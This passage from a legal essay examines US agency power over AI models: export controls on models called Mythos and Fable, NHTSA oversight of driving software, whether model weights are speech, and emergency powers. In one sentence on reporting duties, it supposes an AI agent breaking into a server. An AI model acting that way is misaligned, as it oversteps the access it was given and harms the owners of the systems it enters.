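| Fair procedure | No full rulemaking, but comments under paperwork law | Hearing if the company resists | Hearing, or a settlement with public comment | Exempt, with 90 minutes' verbal notice |
| Published rules and reasons | Public terms and answers to comments | Public defect report | Public complaint and order | Private letter, later leaked |
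| Equal treatment | Same terms for all 106 companies | One legal test, but NHTSA picks the cases | One company at a time, under commissioners the president can dismiss | One company, although rival models found the same flaws |
| Route to challenge | Federal court | Federal court, for the manufacturer | Federal appeals court | No APA review, and the one known customer suit ended without a ruling |

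### Whether model weights are speech

Restrictions on AI models may also conflict with the First Amendment. If publishing something is speech, a rule that requires a government licence before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

The closest precedents are challenges to 1990s export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over his own program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

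An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights, because people read source code but nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers that only a machine can use. Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they select and arrange posts. He argues that training a model to answer in some ways and refuse others involves similar choices.

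The argument against protecting model weights seems stronger, but it does not settle whether Commerce's action in June was constitutional. Commerce cut off a service that answers questions, and the First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive information as well as to publish it. The status of weights matters more for a ban on releasing an open model, because the government would be forbidding publication itself. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate such models.

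Commerce would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices accepted that national security can justify a heavy burden on speech. But Congress had passed that law specifically for apps under foreign control, and the Court gave weight to Congress's judgement. A court would have less reason to defer to a letter from one official to one company.

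Congress could make the dispute less important by building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not they are speech, as *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to approve a film promptly or go to court, and to bear the burden of proof there. Anthropic's draft bill, under which Commerce would have to go to court first, is closer to that approach than the FRONTIER Act, which would leave the developer to start the case.

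Reporting duties raise a smaller First Amendment issue, because they compel companies to speak. According to a separate Lawfare article, courts normally apply their strictest test to laws that dictate what someone must say, a more lenient one to commercial speech, and a still more lenient one when a company must disclose plain facts about its own product. An order to report when an AI agent broke into a server should therefore survive a First Amendment challenge, but one requiring a company to publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to attack.

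### Broad words, inaction and emergencies

Supporters of wide agency powers can fairly answer complaints about old statutes by noting that Congress chose general words such as "defect" and can amend an Act if it dislikes the results, as it did with the FTC's unfairness power.

The answer works when the ordinary meaning of the words covered the action from the start, but less well when officials find a new meaning. Congress cannot correct them as easily as it granted the power, because the president who benefits can veto the correction and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. Chief Justice Roberts made this point about tariffs in the Supreme Court's February decision, and Justice Gorsuch made a similar one about the FTC in *Slaughter*. Congress's silence after a new use of power may mean only that it lacks the votes to override a veto.

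A second reply is that inaction is also a decision. If NHTSA leaves a faulty taxi on the road, children outside a school bear a risk that they did not consent to either. But the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Courts can be stricter when an agency refuses to make a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court required the agency to justify its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases.

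This is a good reason to apply the tests to inaction too. NHTSA publishes a summary when it closes an investigation without a recall, but nobody outside government can see a comparable explanation when reviewers let a frontier model go ahead. However, while the risk of inaction is a reason for an agency to use the powers it has, it gives a court no basis for deciding how far those powers extend.

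The hardest case is when an official sees a real danger but has no suitable power to address it. Suppose Commerce had solid evidence in June that a foreign military was about to use Mythos against American hospitals. Few people would want the secretary to wait for Congress to pass a bill, and many would say he had a duty to act.

Even then, it matters whether he is using a granted power or stretching one Congress made for another purpose. When NHTSA pursues a fault in driving software, it protects the same people from the same kind of harm Congress had in mind in 1966, and the remedy is still a free repair. Controls on Mythos to keep it from a foreign military would also fit the purpose of export law, whatever the doubts about the word "export". Using the same law against Fable because of a jailbreak, which cut Americans off from a consumer product, is much further from that purpose.

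Agencies also tend to keep relying on powers they have stretched. For decades the FTC used a provision on court injunctions to recover money for consumers, often in deserving cases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision had never allowed this. The commission immediately lost one of its most useful remedies, and consumers were worse off because it had relied on a power it did not have.

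An official who stretches a power in an emergency can reduce the damage by giving reasons promptly, ending the measure soon and asking Congress for proper authority. Commerce ended the June controls within three weeks but never published its evidence. By October, a senior Pentagon official was describing export controls as a suitable way to keep AI companies in line, which is hard to reconcile with treating their use as an emergency exception.

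### Missing rulings and records

The largest dispute about Commerce's June letter is whether remote use of a model is an export. A court could decide this if Commerce sends another such letter and the ban lasts long enough for a judge to rule. Congress could also settle the question for future cases by passing the Remote Access Security Act, though that would supply the authority that critics say Commerce lacked.

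Commerce could release its records to show whether it had identified these models, or a category that included them, through the process in section 4817. A record of this would greatly strengthen its claim to authority, but without one, that ground would probably fail.

An appeal against Judge Lin's decision would test how closely courts will examine the motives of officials who cite national security. No Supreme Court majority has yet said whether the major questions doctrine applies to security powers outside taxation. A ruling on a ban on open weights would show most directly whether weights are speech.

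For vehicles, NHTSA's rule on driving competence will be the decisive document, if the agency finishes it. A lawsuit would almost certainly follow, and judges would have to decide whether the power over vehicle performance that Congress granted in 1966 covers testing how well a car drives itself.
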